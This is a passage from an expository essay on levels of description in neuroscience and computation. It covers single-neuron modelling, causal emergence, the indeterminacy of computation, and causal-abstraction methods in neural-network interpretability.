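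Rosas and colleagues also apply their theory to a Hopfield network, a simple version of the memory networks that Rolls describes. Each neuron is either on (1) or off (−1), and each memory is a pattern of these values. The overlap between the network's current state and a stored memory is the share of neurons that match minus the share that don't. If 80 out of 100 neurons match, the overlap is 0.6, no matter which 80 they are.

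With connections of the standard form, the total input to a neuron is

input to neuron *j* = Σ (value of neuron *j* in a pattern × present overlap with that pattern)

summing over all the stored patterns. The inputs determine the probability of every possible next state, so the present overlaps are enough to predict the next overlaps. We can describe recall without recording which neurons are on, although neurons do all the work. This is exact only if each neuron also has a connection to itself, as it does in Rosas and colleagues' formula. Many versions of the model leave these connections out, and a neuron's input then depends slightly on its own present state as well. With one stored pattern and 100 neurons, this changes the input by 0.01.

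The example shows that a network of neurons can have closed levels, but its connections follow a formula that nobody expects a real brain to follow exactly. Testing a brain for closure is also difficult because, as Rosas and colleagues acknowledge, estimating ε-machines from recordings of large systems isn't straightforward.

Confirming information closure would rule out inter-level computations in only one direction. We wouldn't need the components to predict the whole, but we might still need the whole to predict a component. In the mixture of droplets and enzymes, for example, totals may be enough to predict totals, but the rule for a single protein still includes the droplets. To check for such a rule, we have to test predictions about the component as well as the whole.

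## The costs of leaving levels out and of putting them in

A coarse description of a brain is rarely an exact abstraction of a detailed one, so leaving out a level usually loses some accuracy. Including the level means measuring the extra parts, simulating them and making sense of the result.

### What can go wrong without a level

The most obvious problem with leaving out a level is that it can cause prediction errors. If neurons do more than add up their inputs, a model that only adds them will sometimes be wrong about when the neurons fire.

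A model can also predict well until somebody intervenes in a new way. Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, discuss total cholesterol, which researchers once treated as a cause of heart disease. The total combines two kinds, HDL and LDL. Suppose HDL protects the heart and LDL harms it, and most people's diets raise both together, with the harm outweighing the benefit. Total cholesterol will then predict heart disease. But a drug that raises only HDL will raise the total and lower the risk, while a model based on the total will predict a higher risk.

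A simplified model can fail under new conditions even if nobody intervenes. Some models of neural activity use only how often each cell fires and how strongly each pair of cells is correlated, and they reproduce the activity of small groups well. Dehghani (2026), in *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?*, points out that we should expect this in small groups that fire rarely, whatever the real interactions are. In larger populations responding to natural stimuli, the models need extra terms for three or more cells at once, which tests on small groups alone would not have revealed.

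### Fitting artificial networks to one neuron

Theoretical neuroscientists often leave out everything inside the neuron. In the simplest models, a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. Such a model is called a point neuron because all its inputs meet at a single point, with no dendrites.

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to find out how much this simplification omits. They started with a detailed simulation of a neuron from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, which other researchers had based on the shape of a real cell. The simulation divides the dendrites into short compartments, each with its own ion channels, and calculates how each compartment's voltage changes. Beniaguev and colleagues sent random trains of pulses to synapses all over the dendrites and recorded the neuron's voltage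 and output pulses every millisecond.

They then trained artificial neural networks to predict the neuron's output from the same inputs. If a network with only one layer of units between input and output can do this, the neuron's overall behaviour is fairly simple, however complicated its chemistry is.

In the first test of the method, a network with a single inner unit almost perfectly reproduced a point neuron with 100 synapses. Matching the detailed neuron well required seven layers of 128 units each. The published version of the study, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers. The seven-layer network scored 0.991 on a standard test of prediction. This score is the probability that the network rates firing as more likely at a randomly chosen moment when the neuron fired than at one when it didn't.

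Beniaguev and colleagues also removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation. Its excitatory synapses have AMPA and NMDA receptors, and both open when transmitter arrives. The current through an NMDA receptor also depends steeply on the voltage of the surrounding membrane, so the effect of one synapse depends on whether its neighbours have been active in the last few tens of milliseconds. Without NMDA receptors, a network with a single inner layer of 128 units matched the neuron about as well as seven layers had before. Most of the extra depth had therefore been needed to model this interaction between neighbouring synapses. The neuron still wasn't a point neuron, since a network with only one inner unit failed to match it.

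The NMDA receptors also affected which inputs mattered. In the version without them, the fitted network gave almost no weight to synapses on the apical tuft, the cluster of branches furthest from the cell body. With the receptors, some units depended heavily on those synapses. A model fitted to the neuron while a drug was blocking the receptors could therefore ignore inputs that would matter once the drug wore off.

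### How much this tells us about real neurons

The study gives a good reason not to treat this kind of neuron as a point neuron when the aim is to predict individual pulses to the millisecond, but it is weaker evidence about how many layers deep a neuron is. Beniaguev and colleagues acknowledge that their figure is an upper bound, since their training may have missed a smaller network that works just as well, and they tried only two types of network.

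Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, tried another type of network, whose units keep a slowly fading memory of earlier inputs. The smallest version that matched the same simulated neuron had about 8,000 adjustable numbers, compared with about 10 million in the earlier network. The earlier network's size was apparently due more to its type than to the neuron. But they also found that accuracy fell when they simplified the part of their model that combines inputs, so giving a point neuron a memory isn't enough.

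The network depth needed also depends on what we want to predict. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel found in 2003 that predicting a similar neuron's output required a network of at least two layers, one for the dendrites and one for the cell body. Studies of that period predicted a neuron's average firing rate, which is much easier to predict than the timing of every pulse.

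A more serious limitation is that the networks copied a simulation. If the simulation has too many NMDA receptors, or has them in the wrong places, the networks' depth partly reflects that mistake. The inputs were also random, and a real neuron might mostly receive patterns for which a simpler description would be enough. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, a summary from the research centre where Beniaguev and colleagues worked, leaves the question of how much of this capacity the brain uses to future studies.

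Some of those studies have now appeared. *What can a neuron compute* (2026) found that a neuron performed markedly worse on computational tasks when its NMDA-dependent mechanisms were removed or the structure of its dendrites was collapsed. Scientific American reported in 2026 on recordings from living animals in which activity in the dendrites sometimes preceded activity in the cell body or preserved traces of the past. The recordings are better evidence that dendrites compute something of their own, because they don't depend on a simulation being right, but they don't establish how much the rest of the brain relies on that computation.

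Other recordings seem to support treating neurons as simple units. Dehghani discusses an analysis in which a model that adds up the separate influences of fairly few other neurons accounted for more than 90 per cent of the uncertainty about a neuron's output in mice, and 62 per cent in the roundworm *C. elegans*. Dehghani responds that a model can predict well at the scale of a recording without identifying the computation inside the cell.

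An invented neuron illustrates the point. It has two dendritic branches with three inputs each, and every input is either 0 or 1. The probability that the neuron fires is

*P* = 0.06 + 0.40(*x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ + *x*₄*x*₅*x*₆)

so a branch contributes only when all three of its inputs are on. The best additive model of the six inputs captures just 55 per cent of the information they carry about firing. If we record one variable for each branch instead, an additive model captures 81 per cent of the available information, and with one variable for the cell body it captures 99 per cent. The neuron has not become any simpler. The coarser recordings carry less information about firing, and most of what they still carry happens to be additive.

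This example doesn't undermine the figure for mice, because that figure is a share of all the uncertainty about a neuron's output, not just of the information that survives in the recording. If an additive model accounts for 90 per cent of that uncertainty, at most 10 per cent is left for anything more complicated among the recorded neurons. But those neurons need not be the cell's actual inputs, so we can learn little from the result about how its dendrites combine signals. Someone who wants to predict one neuron's activity from the activity of others may lose little by using simple units, but predicting the effect of an NMDA-blocking drug requires the level below.

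### What the detail costs

*Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Henry Markram and colleagues, 2015) describes one of the most detailed simulations of brain tissue, built by the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland. It models about 0.3 cubic millimetres of a young rat's cortex, with roughly 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. The team sorted the neurons into 55 types by shape, which allows for 55 × 55 = 3,025 kinds of connection. Experimenters had measured only a small fraction of these, so the team filled the gaps with general rules, such as how close an axon must pass to a dendrite for a synapse to form.

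The simulation reproduced a range of experimental results without further tuning and linked chemistry to the behaviour of the whole tissue. When the researchers lowered the concentration of calcium around the simulated cells, synapses released transmitter less reliably, and the neurons went from firing together in bursts to firing at different times. They could not have run this test on a model without the chemistry of transmitter release, because it would have had no calcium level to change.

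It is harder to say which of the other details mattered. In 2016 Christian Rössert and colleagues replaced each neuron in the model with a point neuron, fitted near a chosen level of activity, and corrected for how dendrites smooth incoming signals. The simplified circuit agreed well with the original in most of their tests, so much of what the detailed model did seems not to have required detailed dendrites, at least near that level of activity. The original model also left out long-term changes in synapses and had no body to control, so it explained nothing about learning or behaviour.

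Detail can also bring in numbers that the data don't determine. Suppose a membrane has two kinds of leak channel that let the same ions through. We can work out only their total conductance from the voltage, say 10 units, so conductances of 3 and 7 fit as well as 6 and 4. Both versions of the model predict the normal voltage correctly. But if a drug blocks the first kind of channel, 7 units remain in one version and 4 in the other. Including both kinds lets us model the drug, but we can't predict its effect until somebody measures the two conductances separately.

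A more practical drawback of including detail is computing time. A simulation of one detailed neuron involves thousands of equations, and the artificial network that Beniaguev and colleagues fitted to their simulation runs several orders of magnitude faster. Oláh, Pedersen and Rowan (2022), in *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, similarly used artificial networks to speed up simulations of whole circuits. In models at the other extreme, each equation stands for hundreds of thousands or millions of neurons. Davison and Appukuttan (2022), in *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry*, note that these models run on an ordinary desktop computer and have helped researchers understand how activity is coordinated across the whole brain.

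A detailed model may also apply to fewer cases. The layer 5 simulation describes one kind of cell in one species. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that networks fitted to models of human neurons were less accurate than networks of the same size fitted to models of rat neurons. Findings about the rat cell may therefore not apply to the human one. A point neuron is a less accurate model of either cell, but it applies to both.

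Finally, adding detail can make a model harder to understand. Beniaguev and colleagues call extracting general principles from detailed simulations a daunting task. Replacing the simulation with a seven-layer network helped only partly. They could see which synapses the first layer responded to and at what delays, but the later layers mix these responses in ways that are much harder to describe.

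Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, discuss a case where this is almost the only difficulty left. People who study artificial neural networks can read every weight exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any unit. They have the equivalent of complete data about a brain, and they still often don't know how a network solves its task. So more data about neurons would not be enough to explain a brain, even if collecting it took no effort.

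Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that turning a low-level explanation into a higher-level one may be difficult or even impossible. They compare this to physics, where they say it is not generally known whether the laws of thermodynamics can be derived from those of particle physics. If explanations of a network's parts resemble quantum mechanics, they may not answer questions that are more like those of biology or social science. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think this limit can be overcome, and the comparison supports that view better than the pessimistic one. Physicists have derived a good deal of thermodynamics from assumptions about particles, but they needed statistical concepts that don't appear in a list of particles and their positions.

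### Causal emergence

In *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that a coarser description can carry more causal information than a complete one. He calls this causal emergence. On this view, a coarse description can be worth keeping despite these costs, even if data and computers were unlimited.

Hoel measures causal information by imagining an experiment. We set a system to each of its *n* possible states equally often and see what state it moves to next. The effective information is the number of bits that the state we set gives us about the next state:

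EI = (1/*n*) Σ *D*(effects of state *i* ‖ average effects)

*D* measures, in bits, how much the effect of setting one state differs from the average effect across all states. EI is high when each state reliably leads to a different next state, and low when the next state is random or many states lead to the same one.

One of Hoel's examples is a system with eight states. It moves at random among the first seven, but if it is in the eighth it stays there. Averaged over all eight starting states, each state has a 1/8 probability of coming next.

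- From any of the first seven states, the next state is one of those seven, each with probability 1/7. The difference from the average is log₂[(1/7)/(1/8)], or about 0.193 bits.
- From the eighth state, the next state is certain. The difference is log₂[1/(1/8)], which is 3 bits.

The effective information is therefore (7 × 0.193 + 3)/8, or about 0.54 bits. If we merge the first seven states into one, the new description has two states, each of which always leads to itself, so the effective information is 1 bit. Merging the states discards detail but raises the effective information by almost half a bit. Hoel compares the merged description to an error-correcting code, which gets a message through a noisy channel by using only signals that the receiver can reliably tell apart.

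Eberhardt and Lee object that the measure depends on how often we set the system to each state, and that nothing in the system determines this. Hoel requires the states in each description to be equally likely, so if we merge seven of the system's eight states into one, we go from setting the eighth state one time in eight to setting it one time in two.

In this example, that change accounts for the entire gain. Suppose we keep the original experiment and set the merged state seven times in eight. The information is then

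−(7/8) log₂(7/8) − (1/8) log₂(1/8) ≈ 0.54 bits

which is what we had before. Or suppose we keep all eight states but choose the eighth half the time and share the other half equally among the rest. The detailed description then carries 1 bit too. For any fixed set of interventions, merging states can never increase the information, because we can always work out the merged state from the detailed one.

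The averaging can also hide real differences. Eberhardt and Lee give an example with three states, in which the first moves to the third with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.1. Despite this difference, Hoel's measure is higher when the first two are merged (0.6788 bits) than when they are kept separate (0.6787 bits). An intervention on the merged state is then ambiguous in the same way as an intervention on total cholesterol. In another of their examples, merging two states raises the measure if we observe the system at every step, but not if we observe it at every second step. It seems odd that the existence of a causal level should depend on how often we observe the system.

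In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, Dewhurst (2020) again raises the problem of fat-handed interventions. An intervention on a merged state also changes the detailed state beneath it, so merging states changes only our description of the system. Dewhurst accepts that the coarser description captures real patterns and can be more informative and more useful for planning interventions, but denies that it reveals any additional causal power.

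### Hoel's revision

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, replies to the objection about interventions with a new measure, based on two older ideas about causes. A cause is sufficient for an effect to the extent that the effect follows when the cause occurs. It is necessary to the extent that the effect fails to occur without it:

- sufficiency = *P*(effect | cause)
- necessity = 1 − *P*(effect | some other state instead of the cause)

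In the eight-state system, being in state 3 is only 1/7 sufficient for moving to state 5. The merged states are fully sufficient and fully necessary for what follows them, however often we set each one. Hoel still recommends treating all states equally, but reports that coarser descriptions can score higher on the new measure even when both descriptions use the same interventions.

This answers the objection for sufficiency and necessity. It is less convincing for Hoel's information-based version of the measure, which in effect divides the information by the most that a system with that number of states could carry. With the original interventions, both descriptions of the eight-state system carry 0.54 bits. The merged description scores 0.54 and the detailed one 0.18 only because the maximum is 1 bit for two states and 3 bits for eight.

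The comparison of sufficiency also changes the effect as well as the cause. State 3 is a poor predictor of state 5, but it is fully sufficient for the system to stay among the first seven states. If we keep that coarser effect fixed, the merged state's only advantage is in necessity. State 3 isn't needed, because any of the other six would have had the same effect. Hoel makes a similar point about a thermostat that reads 20 degrees. The reading depends on the room's temperature but not on the exact arrangement of the molecules, since many other arrangements would have produced the same reading.

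On this interpretation, Hoel and the critics hold fairly similar views. A coarse cause can be the better answer to a question about a coarse effect, as Woodward's rule of conditional irrelevance would also suggest. Eberhardt and Lee recommend coarsening causes and effects separately for this reason. A goalkeeper facing a penalty needs only a rough description of the kick to know whether the ball will go left or right, but needs a precise one to predict exactly where it will land.

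Hoel has also given up the idea of a single best level. The original theory picked out the scale with the most effective information, while the new one calculates what each scale adds along a path from the most detailed description to a coarse one. Jansma and Hoel (2025), in *Engineering Emergence*, extend this to all the possible scales of a system, and distinguish "top-heavy" systems from "bottom-heavy" ones by where most of the contribution lies. So even if we accept the revised theory, it does not justify leaving out the lower levels in every case, because they may make a contribution of their own.

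### What the detail is worth to someone

The philosopher David Kinney proposes a way to weigh a gain in accuracy against the cost of getting it in *On the Explanatory Depth and Pragmatic Value of Coarse-Grained, Probabilistic, Causal Explanations* (2019). He uses decision theory to measure the value of information. On Kinney's account, a finer description is worth having if it would improve our decisions, on average, by more than it costs.

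We can apply this to cholesterol with some invented numbers. A patient has a high total, and the doctor thinks it equally likely that HDL or LDL is responsible. A treatment would do 10 units of good if the cause is LDL and 6 units of harm if it is HDL. If the doctor knows only the total, the best choice is to treat, with an expected benefit of

½ × 10 − ½ × 6 = 2

If a test distinguishes the two kinds, the doctor can limit treatment to cases where LDL is responsible, and the expected benefit is ½ × 10 = 5. The finer description is therefore worth 3 units, and the doctor should skip the test if it costs more than that. If the treatment were harmless for patients with high HDL, the doctor would treat everyone and the test would be worth nothing, even though the two kinds affect the heart differently.

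This gives us a reason to stop going down through the levels of a mechanism, which purely causal standards have trouble providing. The drawback is that a good explanation for one person may be a bad one for another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept something similar for artificial networks, since someone who only wants to steer a network roughly can use a less precise explanation than someone who must guarantee its safety.

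Kinney's approach is harder to apply to basic research, where nobody knows yet what decisions the results will inform. It also requires an estimate of what we would learn from the finer description. A doctor can base that estimate on earlier patients, but a neuroscientist who has never measured a level has little to base it on.

People seem to make this kind of trade-off without being taught to. In *Building Compressed Causal Models of the World* (2024), Kinney and the psychologist Tania Lombrozo reported six main studies in which more than 2,000 participants judged causal models that described the same situation in more or less detail. As Kinney and Lombrozo predicted, participants preferred the more compressed model as long as the information it left out made no difference to the decisions they expected to face, and otherwise accepted the extra detail. This is evidence about which descriptions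 people prefer, and people could still be wrong about which details they will need. But the preference may help explain why scientists who study the same neuron for different purposes disagree about how much of it to describe.

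## When one mechanism fits several computations

We may not know which computation a mechanism performs even after we have chosen a level of description and measured everything at it, because several computations can fit the same physical process.

### A rock that runs every program

In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. Suppose an automaton alternates between ON and OFF. A rock warming in the sun passes through physical states *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and *r*₄ without repeating any. If we call *r*₁ and *r*₃ ON, and *r*₂ and *r*₄ OFF, the rock goes through the same sequence as the automaton. We can match the rock to another automaton just by sorting its states differently.

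John Searle argued more broadly in 1992 that nothing in physics makes a state a symbol, so whether an object follows a program depends on how somebody interprets it. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, discuss a recent version of this argument, in which one person reads a changing voltage as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and another reads it as stock-market prices.

The rock seems to run the program only because we chose the labels after seeing what it did. We can't use them to work out what it would have done if a cloud had covered the sun. The states of a computation usually have several components, such as the digits and carries in the adder. David Chalmers replied to Putnam in 1996 that a physical system implements a computation only if each component corresponds to a part of the system and those parts would affect one another as the computation's rules require,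 even in circumstances that never arise. The rock has no part that holds a carry and that we could change to alter the next digit.

Chalmers's requirement about parts also excludes some devices that would give the right answer for any input. A device that looks up each of the adder's 256 sums in a table doesn't implement column-by-column addition, because no part of it passes a carry from one column to the next.

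### One gate, two functions

Chalmers's requirement still leaves some choices open, because the same causal structure can fit more than one computation. One example is a gate that outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| Low, high | Low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
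| High, low | Low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| High, high | High | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Under the usual labels, this is an AND gate. If we reverse the labels, it is an OR gate, because it outputs 1 whenever at least one input is 1. No experiment on the gate can show which description is right, since both correctly predict every voltage. Oron Shagrir, Joe Dewhurst, and Nir Fresco and colleagues have written about this problem, known as the indeterminacy of computation. It is much more limited than Putnam's problem, because no choice of labels makes this gate an XOR gate.

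The effect of reversing the labels also depends on the level we look at. In the adder, every AND gate becomes an OR gate and vice versa, and every XOR gate becomes a gate that puts out 1 when its inputs match. But a full adder still adds three binary digits. Its rule for the carry is now

(A OR B) AND (C OR (A matches B))

which gives the same carry as the old rule. The arithmetic unit as a whole does change slightly. Its rightmost column has no incoming carry, so that wire stays at a low voltage, which now counts as a 1. The unit therefore adds its two numbers and then adds one more. The voltages that stood for 6 + 3 = 9 now stand for 9 + 12 + 1 = 22, if we count the final carry as 16.

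In some cases, the computation depends on how we group voltages as well as what we call them. Shagrir describes a gate with three voltage ranges. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and in the middle range otherwise. The device is an AND gate if we count the low and middle ranges as 0 and the high range as 1, but an OR gate if we count the middle range as 1 too.

### What might settle the matter

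Philosophers have proposed several ways to decide which computation such a mechanism performs. Shagrir appeals to content, or what the states represent. Suppose a vault opens when its two-range gate puts out a high voltage, and each high input means that someone has turned a key. We would naturally call this an AND gate, because opening the vault takes both keys. Now suppose the same gate controls a fire alarm, where a low input means that a sensor has detected smoke and a low output sounds the siren. We would naturally call this an OR gate, because smoke at either sensor sounds the siren.

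Others appeal to the task the device performs for its users, or to the wider mechanism it belongs to. The alarm's task is to warn people about smoke, and the siren responds to a low output. Both facts seem to support the view that the device computes OR.

None of this settles which labels are correct for the two-range gate. "The siren sounds if either sensor detects smoke" means the same as "the siren stays silent only if neither sensor detects smoke." We can know what every voltage represents, what the alarm is for and what the siren does, and still write "smoke" as either 0 or 1. From the content, we can tell that the gate computes whether there is smoke at either sensor, but this is true under both labelings. Dewhurst identifies the computation by the physical pattern that the two descriptions share, which seems right for such a gate.

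The wider mechanism is more helpful when a gate has three voltage ranges. If the next device responds to middle voltages as it does to low ones, we can group the two ranges together, as we grouped 3.1 and 4.7 volts in the adder. But a gate may send its output to two devices, one that responds to middle voltages as it does to low ones and another that responds to them as it does to high ones. The gate then supplies the first device with the result of an AND and the second with the result of an OR, so both descriptions of the gate are correct.

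### Recarving a system's variables

So far we have relabelled or regrouped the values of a system's variables, but we can also replace the variables themselves. Geiger and colleagues call this translation when the new variables contain exactly the same information as the old ones. For example, if two units in a network have values of 7 and 3, we can record their average, 5, and half their difference, 2, and recover the original values from those. To raise the average by one without changing the difference, we have to raise both units by one.

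They use a second circuit to show how much a translation can change. Both circuits decide whether two pairs of objects are alike. In the original three-gate circuit, *B*₁ compares the first pair, *B*₂ compares the second, and *C* compares the results. In the new circuit, *D*₁ compares the first pair, but *D*₂ takes all four inputs and computes the final answer in one step. *C* then copies *D*₂, and nothing depends on *D*₁.

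The new circuit has no part that compares only the second pair. But we can work out *B*₂ from *D*₁ and *D*₂, since it is 1 when they are equal and 0 when they differ. Suppose the inputs are 1, 0, 1 and 1. The first pair differs and the second matches, so *D*₁ and *D*₂ are both 0. They are equal, so *B*₂ is 1, which is correct because the second pair matches.

We also have to translate interventions. Suppose we want to set *B*₁ to 1 and leave *B*₂ alone. In the new circuit, we have to fix *D*₁ at 1 and rewire *D*₂ so that it compares only the third and fourth inputs. *D*₂ then becomes 1, and so does the output, just as the output would in the original circuit. If we only change *D*₁ to 1, the output stays at 0, and this translates to a change in both *B*₁ and *B*₂.

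Geiger and colleagues propose that a system implements a computation if the computation is a causal abstraction of the system after a permitted translation. Artificial networks often need some translation, because training tends to spread each piece of information over many units. In one trained network, researchers could not match the three-gate circuit to sets of units until they applied a rotation. A rotation combines units by adding and subtracting their values, much as we did to get the average and the difference. Rewiring *D*₂ is a more drastic step, and many people would deny that the new circuit implements the old one.

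Translation can also hide an inter-level computation, because we can combine a variable for a whole and a variable for its component into one without learning anything new about the mechanism.

### When any translation is allowed

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on translation, causal abstraction tells us almost nothing about which algorithm a network uses. Their theorem allows any reversible translation within each layer of a network. It states that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

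1. We could list the possible inputs one after another, as we can with finite strings of text.
2. Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some pattern of activity in that layer makes the network give that answer.
4. The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order, with at least one spare unit in each layer.
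5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that set variables to values they would take for some input, or after other interventions of this kind.

The proof builds a suitable translation. Since every layer keeps all the information about the input, and there are far more real numbers than inputs, we can choose new variables, each of which alone identifies the layer's whole pattern of activity. Each variable then contains enough information to work out any step of any algorithm.

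Interventions mix variable values from different inputs, which creates combinations that never occur normally. For each combination, we work out the algorithm's answer and pair the combination with a pattern of activity that makes the network give that answer. There are always enough patterns, because a small enough change in activity doesn't change the answer, and so a whole region of patterns gives each answer.

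Suppose a network adds numbers by some unknown method, and we want to show that it uses binary column addition. We test this with a translation between the network's activity and the steps of column addition. If we force the carry from the second column to be 0, column addition gives 5 for 6 plus 3. The translation only has to pair this intervention with a pattern of activity that makes the network output 5. We used column addition to build the translation, so a perfect match is no evidence that the network uses column addition. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as a form of extreme overfitting.

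Geiger and colleagues see the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. It seems to meet the requirements about causes, parts and hypothetical cases that philosophers introduced to answer Putnam. It is weaker in one respect, because it covers only algorithms that give the same answers as the network, whereas Putnam argued that a rock could implement any computation.

The assumptions are also less likely to hold in physical systems than in ideal networks. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers, the networks behind most language models, almost certainly meet the second assumption when their weights are random. But the proof ignores the limited precision of real computers. The translation may also depend on extremely small differences in activity, which noise in a brain would probably obscure.

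### How hard the translations are to learn

A theorem that a translation exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained translations and tested them. They ran a network on one input, replaced a translated variable with its value for another input, and checked whether the network's output matched the algorithm's prediction. The share of matches is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

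In the first experiment, a small network with three layers had learned to judge whether two pairs were alike. With linear translations, which only rotate or reflect the space of unit values, the algorithm that compares each pair separately matched the network much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones. Non-linear translations removed this apparent evidence about where the comparisons happen, because they gave an almost perfect match in every layer. The most complex translations scored above 80 per cent even on a network with random weights, which had not learned the task.

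They also tested language models of four sizes from the Pythia family on sentences like "Ana and Ben met at the station, and Ben gave the ticket to", where the right continuation is "Ana". The algorithm uses the order in which the names appear to choose between them. When the models had random weights, non-linear translations matched the algorithm perfectly to all four sizes. The models with 31 million and 70 million parameters never learned the task, but the translations could still match the algorithm to them after training, though less accurately.

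The largest model, with 410 million parameters, started to succeed at the task only around training step 3,000. An eight-layer translation matched the algorithm to the model almost perfectly from the start of training, while the accuracy of a linear translation rose roughly in line with the model's performance. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes the network can do the task. A complex translation can apparently do much of the task itself, as long as the model retains enough information about the sentence.

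Geiger and colleagues write that Sutter's team found the necessary translations strikingly difficult to identify and could not learn them even with multi-layer networks. This is true of only one of the algorithms, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step. Accuracy for that algorithm stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of translation, about what guessing between two answers would give. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their translation networks were too small, because the layers did seem to contain the information. In most of the other tests, non-linear translations were nearly perfect.

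An important weakness of the language-model translations was their low accuracy on test sentences with names that had not appeared in training. The translations had apparently learned something about the particular names in training rather than a general way to find the variable that records the order of names.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that many explanations can fit a network even when we don't translate its variables at all. They trained a network to compute XOR. It had two inputs, two inner layers of three units each, and one output, which made it small enough for them to check every possible subnetwork.

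They first looked for subnetworks that still computed XOR after everything else was deleted, and then for logic gates that fitted the activity of each remaining unit. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of units that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps when values were swapped between inputs.

| What they counted in one network | Number |
|---|---|
| Subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly | 85 |
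| Ways to interpret those subnetworks as logic gates | 45,543 (about 536 each) |
| Perfect matches between groups of units and the steps of either algorithm | 159 |

Both algorithms had perfect matches, and there were many more to try. For instance, we can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues list 56 formulas for XOR that use only AND, OR and NOT and are no deeper than the network.

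A single unit can allow several interpretations for the same reason Shagrir's three-range gate can. Suppose a unit adds two binary inputs, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. It computes OR if we read both 1 and 2 as true, and AND if we read only 2 as true. Méloux and colleagues treated interpretations that differed only by swapping true and false as the same, so reversed labels do not explain why they found so many.

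The problem became worse in larger networks. As the inner layers widened from two units to five, the median number of gate interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one gate interpretation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the numbers, but the decline levelled off after four functions. A larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s contained 3,209 working subnetworks in its last few layers alone.

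These totals probably overstate the number of rival explanations. Two subnetworks that can each compute XOR may both contribute to the output, just as both kidneys regulate the blood. Deleting the rest of a network also shows what a part can do alone, which may differ from what it does in the intact network. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard that requires an explanation to account for all of a network's states and justify omitting any component.

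The finding that two different algorithms passed the intervention test perfectly is harder to dismiss. The network has only two binary inputs, so only four basic cases could distinguish the algorithms. A brain receives far more varied inputs, which would rule out more algorithms, but it also has far more parts that an algorithm could be matched to.

### Predicting new behaviour

Geiger and colleagues accept the weak notion of implementation, which the theorem shows is easy to satisfy. If we only want to control how a network behaves on a fixed set of inputs, we can use any successful translation. But they deny that every algorithm a network implements explains it well. We usually also want to know how a network will respond to new inputs or change with further learning.

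One example is a child who can judge whether two pairs of pictures are alike when one pair consists of shapes and the other of faces. One explanation is that the child compares the pictures within each pair and then compares the results. If so, the child should also succeed when the faces are replaced with arrows that point up or down, as long as the child can tell the arrows apart. If the child fails, they were probably using a method that works only for faces.

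This idea has some experimental support. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Huang and others used linear translations to find the variables a model relied on. These variables helped predict how well the model would do on altered versions of a task, such as judging whether a price falls within a range after the currency changes.

The requirement also counts against some of the translations that Sutter and colleagues learned, because those failed on new names. The same translations worked on new sentences with familiar names, so whether a translation passes depends on how different the new inputs are from the ones it was learned on.

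Even a demanding version of this requirement would not always leave only one explanation. Two algorithms that give the same output for every input make the same predictions about new inputs, however different their steps. For the XOR network, the only new inputs to try are noisy versions of the same four. We might still distinguish the algorithms by predicting how the network would learn another task, but we would need a theory of how each algorithm affects learning. The requirement is useful for comparing explanations, but not for showing that only one computation is taking place.

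### Limiting the translations

Another response is to permit only some translations, usually linear ones. Neuroscientists often do this because later parts of a brain can probably use information more easily if they can extract it as a weighted sum of signals. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear translations roughly followed the model's own, which also makes them look more trustworthy. Sutter and colleagues find this argument appealing but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even they may add something the model lacks.

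A rule that permits only linear translations can also exclude real variables. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that process symbols one at a time and learned to repeat the series. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position as a size, and no linear translation separates the two. We could permit slightly more complex translations, but then we would need a principled limit on their complexity. Researchers had a similar debate about probes, models trained to read a variable from a network's activity, and never agreed on how complex a probe should be.

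Limiting translations blocks the proof of Sutter's theorem, but it doesn't leave us with a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues found their 159 matches without redefining any variables. Preferring simpler explanations didn't single out one explanation in their experiments either, and they point out that it would be odd to reject a completely different explanation because it uses one more unit.

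### Criteria from the system's own dynamics

Ma and Kanai look to the system itself to determine which computation it performs. They want to know whether computation could be a basis for consciousness, but their two criteria apply to computation more generally. A computational property must stay the same when we rename the system's variables. It must also belong to an organised set of variables that affect one another in ways that interventions can reveal.

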